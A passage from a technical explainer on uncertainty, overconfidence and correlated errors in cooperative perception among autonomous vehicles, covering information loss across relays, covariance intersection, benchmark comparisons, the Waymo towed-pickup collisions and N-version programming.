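Two errors cancel each other, so this grows a little more slowly than simple addition would suggest. It is 10% after one hop, 18% after two and 24.4% after three. The information left in the answer is

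I_n = 1 + e_n log₂ e_n + (1 − e_n) log₂ (1 − e_n)

which gives 0.53 bits after one hop, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three. After ten hops it is below 0.01, and the answer is little better than a coin toss.

Most of the information loss happens in the early hops. The first hop loses 0.47 bits, even though a report that is right 90% of the time sounds fairly good. The receiver also can't detect the loss from the message, because a "yes" after ten hops looks the same as a "yes" after one. A relay that passed on the first car's answer unchanged, with its error rate attached, would keep the remaining 0.53 bits at every hop.

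### The price of wrong confidence

Mutual information is calculated as if the receiver knows how reliable the message is. By this measure, A's report contains the same information whether A states 0.3 m or 0.6 m, because a receiver that knew A states half the correct figure could double it. B doesn't know this, so its planner uses 0.3 m without correcting it.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures what this mistake costs. If p is the true distribution of the errors and q is the distribution the receiver assumes, the divergence is

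D(p ‖ q) = average of ln(p / q), taken over what actually happens

It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with the same centre, a true standard deviation σ and a stated standard deviation s, it becomes

D = ln(s / σ) + σ² / (2s²) − 1/2

For A's report, this is ln(0.5) + 2 − 0.5, or about 0.81 nats. A nat is a unit like the bit, but uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, and equals about 1.44 bits.

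Suppose that before the message arrives, B's uncertainty about the cyclist's position along the street follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 m. A report that correctly stated its error as 0.6 m would then give B 2.13 nats of information. If B instead believes the stated 0.3 m, it loses 0.81 of those nats, more than a third.

The formula isn't symmetric. If the true standard deviation were 0.3 m and A stated 0.6 m, the loss would be only 0.32 nats. Overconfidence causes a greater loss because it assigns almost no probability to large errors that do occur.

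In the relay, overconfidence can make a weak report harmful. Suppose each car assumes that the answer it receives is wrong 10% of the time, however many hops it has made. After three hops, the answer contains 0.198 bits of information, and the mistaken assumption loses 0.124 of them. After four hops, the loss is 0.21 bits, but the answer contains only 0.12. A car that used this answer and assumed a 10% error rate would assign a lower log probability to the truth, on average, than one that ignored the answer and stayed at 50/50.

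### Correct detections in the wrong place

A's detector measures where the cyclist is relative to A. To use that position, B has to convert it to a shared map:

position on map = A's position + (position relative to A, rotated by A's heading)

A pose error is a mistake in A's estimate of its own position or heading, and it misplaces every object A reports. If A is 0.3 m further left than it calculates, every position it sends is off by 0.3 m. The shift from a heading error grows with distance, because it is roughly the distance times the error in radians. A heading error of 0.6° moves an object 10 m away by 0.1 m and an object 50 m away by 0.52 m.

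Errors of this size can make a correct detection count as wrong. Benchmarks commonly require the reported box and the true box to share at least half of the total area they cover. A box shifted sideways fails that test once the shift exceeds a third of its width, which is 0.6 m for a car 1.8 m wide. The receiver then has a false object and a missed one. If it can also see the real car, it may count that car twice.

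Delay causes position errors only for moving objects, and the receiver can often correct most of the error. If the message includes the object's velocity and the time of the measurement, the receiver can shift the object's bounding box to its estimated current position. For example, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves 1 m during a 200 ms delay. If the velocity estimate is off by 0.5 m/s, the correction reduces the position error from 1 m to 0.1 m, as long as she hasn't braked or turned in the meantime. Errors in the sender's estimate of its own pose are harder to correct, because the sender would already have corrected any it had detected.

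A report can also become overconfident on the way. Suppose A's engineers fix its detector so that it correctly states 0.6 m. If A's own position has an error of 0.3 m and its heading an error of 0.5°, the sideways error for a cyclist 30 m away is

√(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.26²) = 0.72 m

The stated 0.6 m is right for the detector but too low for B, unless A or B adds the pose uncertainty.

### When sharing does harm

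Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CoAnchor*, tested several sharing methods under delay and pose error together. One of their datasets was V2V4Real, which contains lidar recordings from cars on real roads. They added random errors to the cars' positions and headings, held back the partner's messages, and compared each method with a car that used only its own sensors. These are the average precision scores for boxes that pass the half-overlap test:

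| Method | No added errors | 300 ms, 0.3 m, 0.3° | 200 ms, 0.6 m, 0.6° | 100 ms, 0.9 m, 0.9° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| CoAlign (corrects pose) | 72.6 | 58.3 | 53.6 | 51.3 |
| ERMVP (learned fusion) | 78.4 | 59.8 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| Pose correction, then delay correction | 74.8 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 56.3 |
| CoAnchor | 77.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.8 |

All the methods helped when the researchers added no errors. With a 200 ms delay, position errors of 0.6 m and angle errors of 0.6°, all six rival methods in the study did worse than a car that ignored its partner. With a longer delay, CoAlign and ERMVP did worse than that car at errors of only 0.3 m and 0.3°. Combined with a delay, position errors of a few tens of centimetres can therefore make sharing harmful.

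The corrections can also introduce errors. CoAlign estimates the pose error by matching objects that both cars have detected and finding the shift that lines them up. Li and colleagues put a CoAlign-style step in front of a delay-correcting method and tested it with a 100 ms delay and no pose error. The score fell from 78.8 to 73.2 because inaccurate boxes and wrong matches led the system to adjust poses that were already correct. In one example, a single mismatched pair was the main reason the whole scene was misaligned.

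CoAnchor reduces this problem by checking its matches over time. It works roughly as follows:

1. Match the partner's objects with the receiver's own, using their recent speeds and the layout of their neighbours.
2. Find the shift and rotation that best line up the matched tracks.
3. Move the partner's objects forward to the present, assuming constant velocity.
4. Compare each matched object with what the receiver sees now, give less weight to pairs that disagree, and repeat the alignment once.

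The comparison in step 4 uses d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the gap between predicted and observed position and heading, and S is the stated uncertainty of that gap. The method uses an observation to correct the predicted object only if d² is at most 7.815, a limit that 95% of correct matches would meet if S were accurate. The check rejects more correct matches if S is too small and accepts more wrong ones if S is too large.

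CoAnchor's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tuned its uncertainty settings on V2V4Real's training data with the same 200 ms delay and pose errors of 0.6 m and 0.6°, while ERMVP trained without any delay or pose error. But the same settings also worked well on the simulated dataset OPV2V, where CoAnchor scored 95.2 under that condition, compared with 84.5 for the best car alone.

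In another set of tests on V2V4Real, by Yang and colleagues, four of the ten sharing methods scored lower than a single car even without added errors. The single car scored 44.0, while V2X-ViT, one of the four, scored 37.2. The group's own method, UECP, scored 63.4. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, V2X-ViT scored about 78 and a single car scored 62.2. The two groups trained and evaluated their systems differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the opposite results for V2X-ViT suggest that whether a method helps depends heavily on how engineers implement it.

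Sharing seems to be more robust on DAIR-V2X, a real dataset in which a car receives data from roadside sensors. Yazgan and colleagues designed their method for late and incomplete messages. It shifts the last feature map it received to account for the sender's own motion and uses the result as a baseline. A second network uses the last four maps to compute a correction for objects that have moved. A gate largely confines this correction to areas where the detector has found something, so a poor correction leaves most of the baseline unchanged.

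With a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, the method scored 66.4 without delay, 64.0 with irregular delays averaging 300 ms, and 63.5 at 500 ms. Another method, LRCP, scored 66.9 without delay but 61.1 at 500 ms. When large patches of the feature map were also missing, the new method scored 62.1 at 500 ms and LRCP scored 60.4. Pose errors lowered the new method's score more, to 58.9 when errors of 0.5 m and 0.5° were added to the 300 ms delay.

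In a roughly comparable test by Yang and colleagues, which covered a somewhat different area, a single car scored 41.3 on DAIR-V2X at the same overlap threshold. Sharing therefore probably still helped at 0.5 m. Roadside sensors can see a lot that a car can't, so their messages may be worth having even when slightly misplaced.

With a 300 ms delay, the shifted map alone scored 62.2 and the method scored 64.0. In a diagnostic test, an ideal correction calculated from the sender's current features scored 66.0, so the method achieved about half of the possible gain over the shifted map.

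### Choosing what to send and what to trust

Uncertainty estimates can help agents spend their bandwidth well and discount weak evidence. In Hao and colleagues' UCP, each drone calculates two maps. The request map is high where the drone has a poor view or its detector can't decide, and the supply map is high where the drone has found objects and is confident about them. For each grid cell, the system multiplies the receiver's request by the sender's supply:

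priority = request of receiver × supply of sender

The sender then transmits only the highest-priority cells. The receiver uses the same maps to decide how much weight to give those cells.

Overconfidence would undermine both maps. A drone that is confidently wrong about a patch of road requests little information there, so it doesn't get the help it needs. Its supply is also high there, so it may pass the mistake on to others.

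UECP uses a different kind of uncertainty, based on how densely the lidar has scanned an area. A network estimates this density for each grid cell, and cells with few points count as uncertain. The method then weights each agent's features by one minus that uncertainty. Yang and colleagues chose point density because it doesn't depend on the detector's output. Weighting by the detector's own confidence can reinforce its errors, because a false object with a high score gets a large weight and is more likely to remain after fusion.

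The results support this explanation. On DAIR-V2X, weighting features by the detector's confidence raised the system's score only from 72.6 with no weighting to 73.6, while the density-based map raised it to 77.6.

Point density doesn't reveal pose errors, however. A car with a pose error of 1 m scans the road as densely as before, so its misplaced features keep their full weight. Yang and colleagues report that UECP outperformed the other methods with pose noise of up to 1 m, but its uncertainty map can't detect the misplacement.

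Neither paper tests whether its uncertainty estimates are calibrated. Hao and colleagues show that wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than correct ones, which helps in deciding what to send first, but the values could all still be far too low. UECP's values also aren't probabilities of error, so a density-based uncertainty of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of detections there will be wrong. Li and colleagues come closest to testing calibration, because they started tuning CoAnchor from the average d² expected if the stated uncertainty were accurate. Their main results are detection scores and running times.

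Detection scores don't measure whether a method's stated confidence is accurate, so a method can top a benchmark even when its confidence is badly wrong. Li and colleagues calculate average precision by pooling all the boxes and sorting them by confidence, so only the order affects the score. If a detector replaced every confidence with its square root, 50% would become 71% and 90% would become 95%, but the order and the average precision would stay the same.

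### What a message is worth

Bits and nats treat all information alike, but B's planner cares about some errors much more than others. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, defines the value of communication as the amount by which it reduces the expected loss from a decision:

value = E[ℓ(X, Y, ψ*(X))] − E[ℓ(X, Y, ψ**(X, Y))]

Here X is what the decision-maker can observe, Y is what only the message reveals, and ℓ is the loss. The policy ψ* is the best without the message, and ψ** is the best with it. If the decision is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, the message's value equals the conditional entropy of Y given X, which is the uncertainty about Y that remains after observing X.

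In one of Xu's examples, a car is considering a lane change next to a truck. The truck brakes 10% of the time. When it does, there is a 60% chance that a vehicle hidden behind it is cutting in. A safe lane change after the truck brakes has a loss of −1 (a benefit), an unsafe one has a loss of 1, and staying in lane has a loss of 0.

Without a message, the car should always stay in lane. A true message about the hidden vehicle lets it change lanes in the 4% of cases where the truck brakes and nothing is cutting in, so the message is worth 0.04.

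Xu proves that this value is never negative, because a decision-maker could always ignore the message. The proof assumes that the message is true. If it is wrong with probability e and the car believes it anyway, the value becomes

0.04 × (1 − e) − 0.06 × e = 0.04 − 0.10e

At an error rate of 10%, the message is still worth 0.03. After three hops of the relay, it is worth about 0.016. The message does harm once it is wrong more than 40% of the time. A car that knew the error rate would ignore the message beyond that point and lose nothing. The sharing methods that scored below a single car could also have ignored the harmful data, but they kept using it.

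In this example, wrong confidence does no harm until it changes the decision. If the true error rate is below 40%, the car should act on the message whether or not it knows the rate. The Kullback-Leibler divergence treats every mismatch as a loss. It is a useful warning when nobody knows what the receiver will do with a message, but it can overstate the harm in a particular case.

The 40% figure depends on Xu's losses, which make a crash only as bad as a successful lane change is good. If a crash were 100 times as bad, a message the receiver believes would be worse than no message once it was wrong more than about 0.7% of the time.

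## Why combining many reports can make a group overconfident

A report that is wrong too often can be worse than no report, so car B may need more than one. If ten cars send B the cyclist's position, B can average them, and errors in opposite directions will partly cancel. This works well if the cars' errors are independent, but if the cars tend to make the same mistakes, most of the error remains. The usual rule for combining estimates still calculates uncertainty as if the errors had cancelled, so the group can be badly overconfident even when every car stated its own uncertainty correctly.

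### The rule for independent estimates

Suppose two agents estimate the same position. Their estimates are x₁ and x₂, with variances P₁ and P₂. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate x and its variance P are

1 / P = 1 / P₁ + 1 / P₂

x = P × (x₁ / P₁ + x₂ / P₂)

Precision is the inverse of variance. The rule weights each estimate in proportion to its precision and adds the precisions to get the precision of the combined estimate. Two estimates with a variance of 1 m² each get equal weights, and the combined variance is 0.5 m².

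If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, we can treat each agent's error as the sum of a shared part with a variance of 0.8 and a private part with a variance of 0.2. Averaging the two estimates halves the private variance to 0.1 but doesn't change the shared part, so the true variance of the average is 0.9. The rule still gives 0.5, so its nominal 95% interval of ±1.39 m contains the true position only about 86% of the time.

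For n agents with variance σ² each and correlation ρ between every pair, the two figures are

stated variance = σ² / n

true variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, more agents make the problem worse:

| Agents | Stated variance | True variance | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 51% |
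| 100 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 17% |

Suppose ten agents each report an estimate with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.8. The average of their reports is only about as accurate as 1.2 independent reports would be. Adding more agents can never bring the variance of the average below 0.8. But if the group treats the reports as independent, the variance it calculates keeps shrinking towards zero as agents are added, so it becomes overconfident.

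Correlation can also make the combined estimate less accurate than one of its inputs. If the first agent's estimate has a variance of 1, the second's has a variance of 4 and the correlation is again 0.8, the rule weights the estimates 80% and 20% and gives a combined variance of 0.8. The true variance is 1.31, so B would get a more accurate estimate by using only the first agent's report.

In principle, agents can avoid this overconfidence by including the correlation between their errors in the calculation. But Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* that the best combination depends on how each pair of errors varies together, which agents can't calculate if they know only their own data. If they assume one plausible value for the correlation instead, the result can still understate the error. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective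 Cognition in Robotics* that sources are routinely not independent in collective settings, where engineers most want to combine them.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (Ahmed and Frémont, 2026) lists several sources of correlated errors: shared starting estimates, overlapping observations, common models of motion and relayed information. Common models of motion are perhaps the least obvious. If two cars both assume that a cyclist will keep a steady speed and she brakes, both will place her too far forward, even if they have never exchanged a message. The effect of relayed information is easier to see, and it can quickly make a group far too confident.

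### Counting the same data twice

Suppose A and B each measure the position of a parked van once, with independent errors that each have a variance of 1 m². A sends its estimate to B, which averages it with its own and correctly states a variance of 0.5 m² for the result.

B then sends this average back to A. A combines it with its original estimate as if it were new evidence, but half of B's average is A's own measurement. This mistake is called double counting. A's new estimate is two-thirds A's measurement and one-third B's. The rule gives a variance of 0.33, but the true variance is 0.56, slightly worse than that of B's average.

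If the cars keep exchanging estimates and neither looks at the van again, the errors develop as follows:

| Messages sent | Stated variance | True variance | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.53 | 18% |

After ten messages, the cars still have only their original two measurements, but they report the van's position to within about 16 cm. If each car sends ten messages a second, this takes half a second. Neither car gets any warning, because their estimates agree more closely with every message. This agreement would be good evidence if the estimates were independent, but here it only shows that the cars have been copying each other.

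Double counting can happen without a direct exchange. If A sends its estimate to B and C, and B combines that estimate with its own and forwards the result to C, C receives A's measurement twice. Such loops are hard to avoid in a large network whose links change as the cars move.

One remedy is for each agent to send only its new measurements, each with an identity number, so that receivers can discard duplicates. This uses more bandwidth than sending a single combined estimate, and every agent has to process everyone else's measurements. Another remedy is to attach a list of the measurements that went into each estimate. To remove a duplicate from a combined estimate, the receiver then needs a record of exactly how the sender used it, and these records grow as reports pass through more agents. Neither method deals with correlation from other causes, such as a shared model of motion.

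### Normalised estimation error squared

To find out whether a combined estimate is overconfident, engineers compare its errors with the uncertainty it states. The usual measure is the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES:

NEES = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

where x is the true state, x̂ is the estimate and P is its stated covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each number in the state and how their errors vary together. In one dimension, the NEES is just the squared error divided by the stated variance.

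If P is correct, the average NEES equals the number of dimensions. Engineers often divide by that number, so the target is 1. An average above 1 means the estimate is overconfident, and one below 1 means it is underconfident. With a correlation of 0.8, the average is 1.8 for two agents and 8.2 for ten. For the two cars that keep exchanging estimates of the van, it reaches 76 after ten messages.

Calculating the NEES requires the true state, which is available in simulation or on an instrumented test track but not in ordinary traffic. In traffic, an agent can compare each new measurement with the one it predicted. CoAnchor used this comparison to check whether a partner's object matched its own. The comparison catches many errors but misses an offset that affects every measurement equally. If a detector always puts the van 1 m too far left, the predicted and new measurements will both be 1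 m too far left, so comparing them won't reveal the offset.

An average NEES near 1 is reassuring only if individual runs are also near 1. A system that averages 0.2 in half its runs and 1.8 in the other half has an overall average of 1, but it is overconfident in the runs that average 1.8.

### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997, is a way of combining estimates without knowing how their errors are correlated. For two estimates, the formula is

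P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P (ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose the value that minimizes P's total variance or volume. The formula resembles the standard rule but averages the precisions instead of adding them, so if both estimates are copies of the same measurement, the stated variance stays the same, as it should.

When two estimates each have a variance of 1, covariance intersection gives a combined variance of 1. The true variance of their average is 0.5 if their errors are independent, 0.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 1 if the errors are identical, so the calculated variance is never too low. It stays at 1 however many times A and B exchange estimates of the van.

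If the two errors are independent, the stated interval is 41% wider than necessary. For ten agents with independent errors, it is more than three times as wide as necessary, and a planner that relies on it may stop when it could safely have used a gap.

In one dimension, covariance intersection can't give a lower variance than the better of its two inputs. It does better when the agents are accurate in different directions. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. Suppose two cars view the van along streets at right angles, each with a standard deviation of 1 m across its line of sight and 3 m along it. Combining their reports by covariance intersection gives a stated standard deviation of 1.34 m in both directions. The standard rule would give 0.95 m, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

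According to Cros and colleagues, earlier work proved that no other linear rule can guarantee a smaller bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. They also note that this guarantee is often too cautious for practical use, because real errors usually have some independent part, such as noise in each agent's own sensor. Split covariance intersection uses this by separating each error into a part that might be correlated and a part known to be independent.

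In the earlier example, where the shared variance is 0.8 and the private variance is 0.2, the split method correctly gives a variance of 0.9 for two agents and 0.82 for ten. But the method requires knowing the split. An engineer who reversed it, using 0.2 for shared and 0.8 for private, would get a stated variance of 0.6 for two agents instead of the true 0.9.

### A test with correlated drone tracks

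In *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested covariance intersection in simulations where two mobile network operators track a drone by radar from their base stations. The operators keep their raw data private and share only their estimates and the associated covariances. Their errors can be correlated because both trackers start from the same initial estimate and follow the same drone with the same motion model.

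To isolate the effect of correlation, the researchers drew artificial errors from normal distributions. They increased the part of the error that the two tracks shared but kept each track's covariance fixed, so neither track became less accurate by itself. They tested each level of correlation with ten random seeds and 500 samples per seed.

As the correlation rose, the rule that assumes independence became increasingly overconfident. Its NEES rose, and its 95% regions contained the true value less often. Covariance intersection was slightly too cautious at every level tested, with a normalised NEES below 1 and coverage above 95%. A reference method given the true correlation stayed close to 1 and 95%. Averaging the two estimates and their covariances was also too cautious, so much of the benefit seems to come from not treating the combined estimate as more precise than the originals.

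The drone's state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, so coverage falls more than it would in one dimension. If both tracks have the same covariance, the formula for the true variance implies that a nominal 95% region contains the true state in about 85% of cases at a correlation of 0.4 and 74% at 0.8.

This test favoured covariance intersection because each track's stated covariance was correct by design, and the method's guarantee depends on that. Suppose car A again reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m when the true value is 0.6 m, while another car correctly reports 0.5 m. In one dimension, covariance intersection picks the estimate with the smaller stated variance, so it discards the other car's estimate and uses A's. Coverage is then 67%, the same as for A alone.

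Li, Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their full simulation, in which the drone made manoeuvres that the trackers' simple motion model didn't include. With strong manoeuvres and a hand-tuned level of uncertainty, the normalised NEES was 3.9 and coverage was 66%. Adjusting the level to fit past radar errors improved the NEES to 1.1 and coverage to 90%, with no clear change in accuracy. When they then used covariance intersection to combine the adjusted tracks and guide the radar, coverage was 100% for gentle manoeuvres but only 89.5% for strong ones.

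Ahmed and Frémont's results suggest a much larger gap. They simulated three drones looking for floating containers and sending their estimates to a boat, which combined them using covariance intersection. The average volume they report for the combined covariances corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 m in each direction, if the uncertainty is similar in all three, while the typical position error was about 4 m. This implies a normalised NEES of nearly 40, although they describe the covariances as conservative. The NEES figure is only a rough estimate, because they don't report it.

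The drones' errors look more like a fixed offset than random noise. The median error for a container was between 2.2 m and 4.7 m, but half of the errors for any one container typically fell within a band 0.2 to 0.4 m wide. All three drones used the same detector and depth-measurement method, so they may well have shared the offset. If so, no weighting of their reports could have removed it.

### The same mistake in every car

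Agents that share a model, training data or conditions are prone to common-mode errors, as a pair of minor collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, shows.

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the pickup was improperly towed and stayed at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going after the collision, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

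Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because it and the other truck persistently pointed in different directions. Most vehicles travel roughly the way they face, so a predictor fitted to ordinary traffic would reasonably predict the same for the pickup, but the pickup was not moving the way it faced.

Waymo's account describes the same wrong forecast in both cars and mentions no message between them. The second car could make the same error on its own. If each car independently mispredicted such a truck once in 1,000 encounters, both would do so once in a million pairs of encounters. But if the cars run the same software and meet the same truck minutes apart, the second is very likely to fail once the first has.

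Combining the two cars' forecasts would not have helped. If both had watched the pickup together, the standard rule would have merged two similar wrong forecasts into one with less stated uncertainty. Covariance intersection would have avoided that extra confidence, but the forecast would still have been wrong. The first car might have prevented the second collision by warning the other car that it had just hit a vehicle it expected to move differently.

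### Whether diversity helps

One response is to use different models and hope they make different mistakes. Software engineers tried this long before driverless cars, under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together once in a million cases.

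Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases.

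The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But their failures tended to coincide, and sometimes eight programs failed on the same input.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares these results with a recent repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used AI coding agents from five vendors instead of students. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages from the original specification, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. The table shows how many of the million inputs made at least two programs fail:

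| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' programs between 7 and 71 times as often. The agents' programs failed together almost the same number of times in all three languages, probably because they failed on largely the same inputs in each. The agents may have misread the same part of the specification. Changing the language seems to have done little to make their mistakes more diverse.

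Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, so people who work separately still go wrong in the same places. A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let θ be the share of all possible programs that fail on a given input. The chance that two independently written programs both fail is then

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

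Programs can fail together more often than independence would predict, even when none copies another, because the same inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a separate 10% chance of failing on any hard input but never fails on the rest. One program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two fail together on 0.01%, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

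Some cyclists are also harder to detect than others. A cyclist who is far away, half hidden and riding into low sun is hard for every camera-based detector to spot, so detectors from two manufacturers may both miss her even if the companies have never shared code.

Diversity still helps in this example, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs fails in 0.028% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a single program. With independent failures, the vote would fail in only 0.0003% of cases.

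Different programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap controls ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways around Gothenburg also ran two programs, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. A car could slow down when two different detectors disagree about a cyclist. This works if one detector is right, but if both miss the cyclist, they agree and the car doesn't slow down.

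In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) measured how strongly errors correlate across models trained on the same data. When they trained several kinds of model to predict house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated, often above 0.7 for models of similar design. Eight models of the same design, each trained with a different input left out, also had moderately to strongly correlated errors.

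The results for images are more encouraging. Two convolutional networks, which process an image through small filters, made very similar errors on photographs of common objects, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model. So a substantial difference in design can reduce shared errors even when the training data are the same.

None of these experiments involved driving, and the researchers deliberately used small training sets of 2,000 images each rather than aiming for the best accuracy. Some of the correlation between errors in the house price predictions also has little to do with the models. If a house sold for far more than its recorded features suggest, every model will underestimate its price. Similarly, a cyclist who turns without warning will surprise every predictor, whatever designs are chosen.

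Reducing the correlation between agents' errors can improve a combined estimate more than adding agents. Ten agents, each with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, have a combined variance of 0.82. Two equally accurate agents with a correlation of 0.2 have a combined variance of 0.6. To find the correlation, engineers have to measure the agents' errors on the same objects at the same moments, because even thorough tests of each agent separately can't reveal it.

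### One fix for the whole fleet

One great advantage of a shared model is that a single fix can correct every car. Waymo developed and tested a change and began installing it on 20 December, nine days after the Phoenix collisions. It had updated the entire fleet by 12 January 2024. With five different predictors, engineers would have had to check each one for the same fault, then fix and test each one that had it.

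Sharing a model also lets a company improve its whole fleet after a rare event. Damage to two bumpers in Phoenix led to better forecasts in every Waymo car, including those in other cities. Other companies with their own models don't automatically get this benefit, and may first learn of such a weakness from a collision of their own.

An update can spread a new fault as quickly as a fix. For example, it might correct forecasts for towed trucks but make forecasts for cyclists slightly worse in every car. A gradual rollout exposes fewer cars to a new fault before it is discovered, but leaves the rest with the old one for longer. Waymo's update took just over three weeks to reach all its cars.

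Whether a shared model is worth the risk depends on whether the agents rely on each other to catch mistakes. If each car drives by its own sensors and a failure causes a small, separate collision, ten failures do about the same total harm whether they happen together or months apart. In that case, a quick fix for all the cars is probably worth more than having different models. The case for different models is much stronger when one agent's job is to catch another's mistakes. A second detector that shares the first one's blind spot adds very little protection, and if the system counts its agreement as independent evidence, the planner may leave the cyclist less room than it would have with one detector.

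## What happens when agents predict one another

A parked van stays where it is, however badly A and B estimate its position, but a moving car's motion depends partly on what the cars around it do. If B acts on its forecast of C's motion, C's reaction can make the forecast wrong even if it was right when B made it.

### One round of the loop

Suppose A's report places the cyclist 1 m closer to B's path than she is. B is turning at 6 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² to avoid her. C is following B and can't see the cyclist. C's predictor learned from recordings in which most cars completed such turns without stopping, so it forecasts that B will continue at 6 m/s. After one second of braking, B is 2 m short of the forecast position. When B stops half a second later, it is 4.5 m short.

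C now has to brake much harder than B's predictor expected. If B's planner reacts to C closing in from behind, B may roll forward to make room, and C then has to forecast B's motion again. C's earlier forecast failed because B was reacting to a message that C never received, even though C's sensors may have measured B perfectly throughout.

The loop also operates over a longer period, from one software version to the next. If B's engineers make it brake more gently, the cars behind it may start to follow more closely. The recordings used to fit B's predictor show how other cars behaved around the old B, so they would then be a less accurate guide to how those cars behave now, even if nobody had changed the other cars' software.

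### Separate and joint forecasts

Many predictors forecast each agent separately. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey from 2025, writes the result as a product of probabilities:

separate: p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(sₙ)

joint: p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

where sᵢ is the future path of agent i. A separate forecast can still use the other agents' past positions. What it leaves out is how one agent's future path depends on another's.

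Suppose cars B and C repeatedly approach a narrow gap from opposite ends. Exactly one gives way each time, and each car goes first in half of the encounters. Separate forecasts that give each car a 50% chance of going first are perfectly calibrated. But multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both go and collide and a 25% chance that both wait, even though neither ever happens.

But if both cars plan around these separate forecasts, they can end up in a real standoff, each waiting for the other. According to *ScePT* (2022), a paper on joint prediction for planners, a robot that avoids every predicted path may come to a standstill.

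Combining separate forecasts afterwards is difficult. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) describes a method that scores each combination by multiplying the confidences of its parts. In the narrow gap, a collision would get the same score as C giving way to B. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, for eight cars with six possible paths each.

Joint predictors learn which agents' paths are likely to occur together. In tests of *Scene Transformer* (2021), the joint version's predicted paths overlapped less often than those of the version that predicted each agent separately. However, the joint version did worse on a measure that scores each agent alone, especially when it had to forecast many agents. A benchmark that uses only such measures could therefore rank a predictor higher even if its predicted paths collide more often.

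A planner can also use a conditional forecast, which fixes B's plan and predicts how C will respond. This is close to what B needs, but a forecast learned from ordinary recordings can be wrong. Drivers usually brake for something real that the driver behind can often see too, so a predictor may learn that C slows down promptly whenever B brakes. But C may respond later if B brakes for a cyclist that only B has been told about.

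### Mode collapse

A joint predictor can return several forecasts that all describe the same outcome. For example, it might give five forecasts in which B goes first and none in which C does. This is a form of mode collapse, in which a model leaves out some distinct possibilities. It is also an extreme form of overconfidence, because the planner gets no warning of an outcome that could still happen.

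Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, looked for this problem in nuScenes. From 16,756 pairs of vehicles, they kept those whose paths started apart but later came within 1.5 m of each other. This removed most pairs in which one car was following the other and left 730. They then required both vehicles to reach the shared stretch within six seconds of each other, which left 351 pairs, about 2% of the total. Only 41 of these were in the test set.

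They identified which vehicle went first by measuring whether the line between the two rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. They also simulated one vehicle speeding up while the other slowed down, and then the reverse, with accelerations low enough to be comfortable. An order counted as feasible if its simulation had no collision. They scored the forecasts only while both orders were still feasible.

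These are the results for forecasts six seconds ahead:

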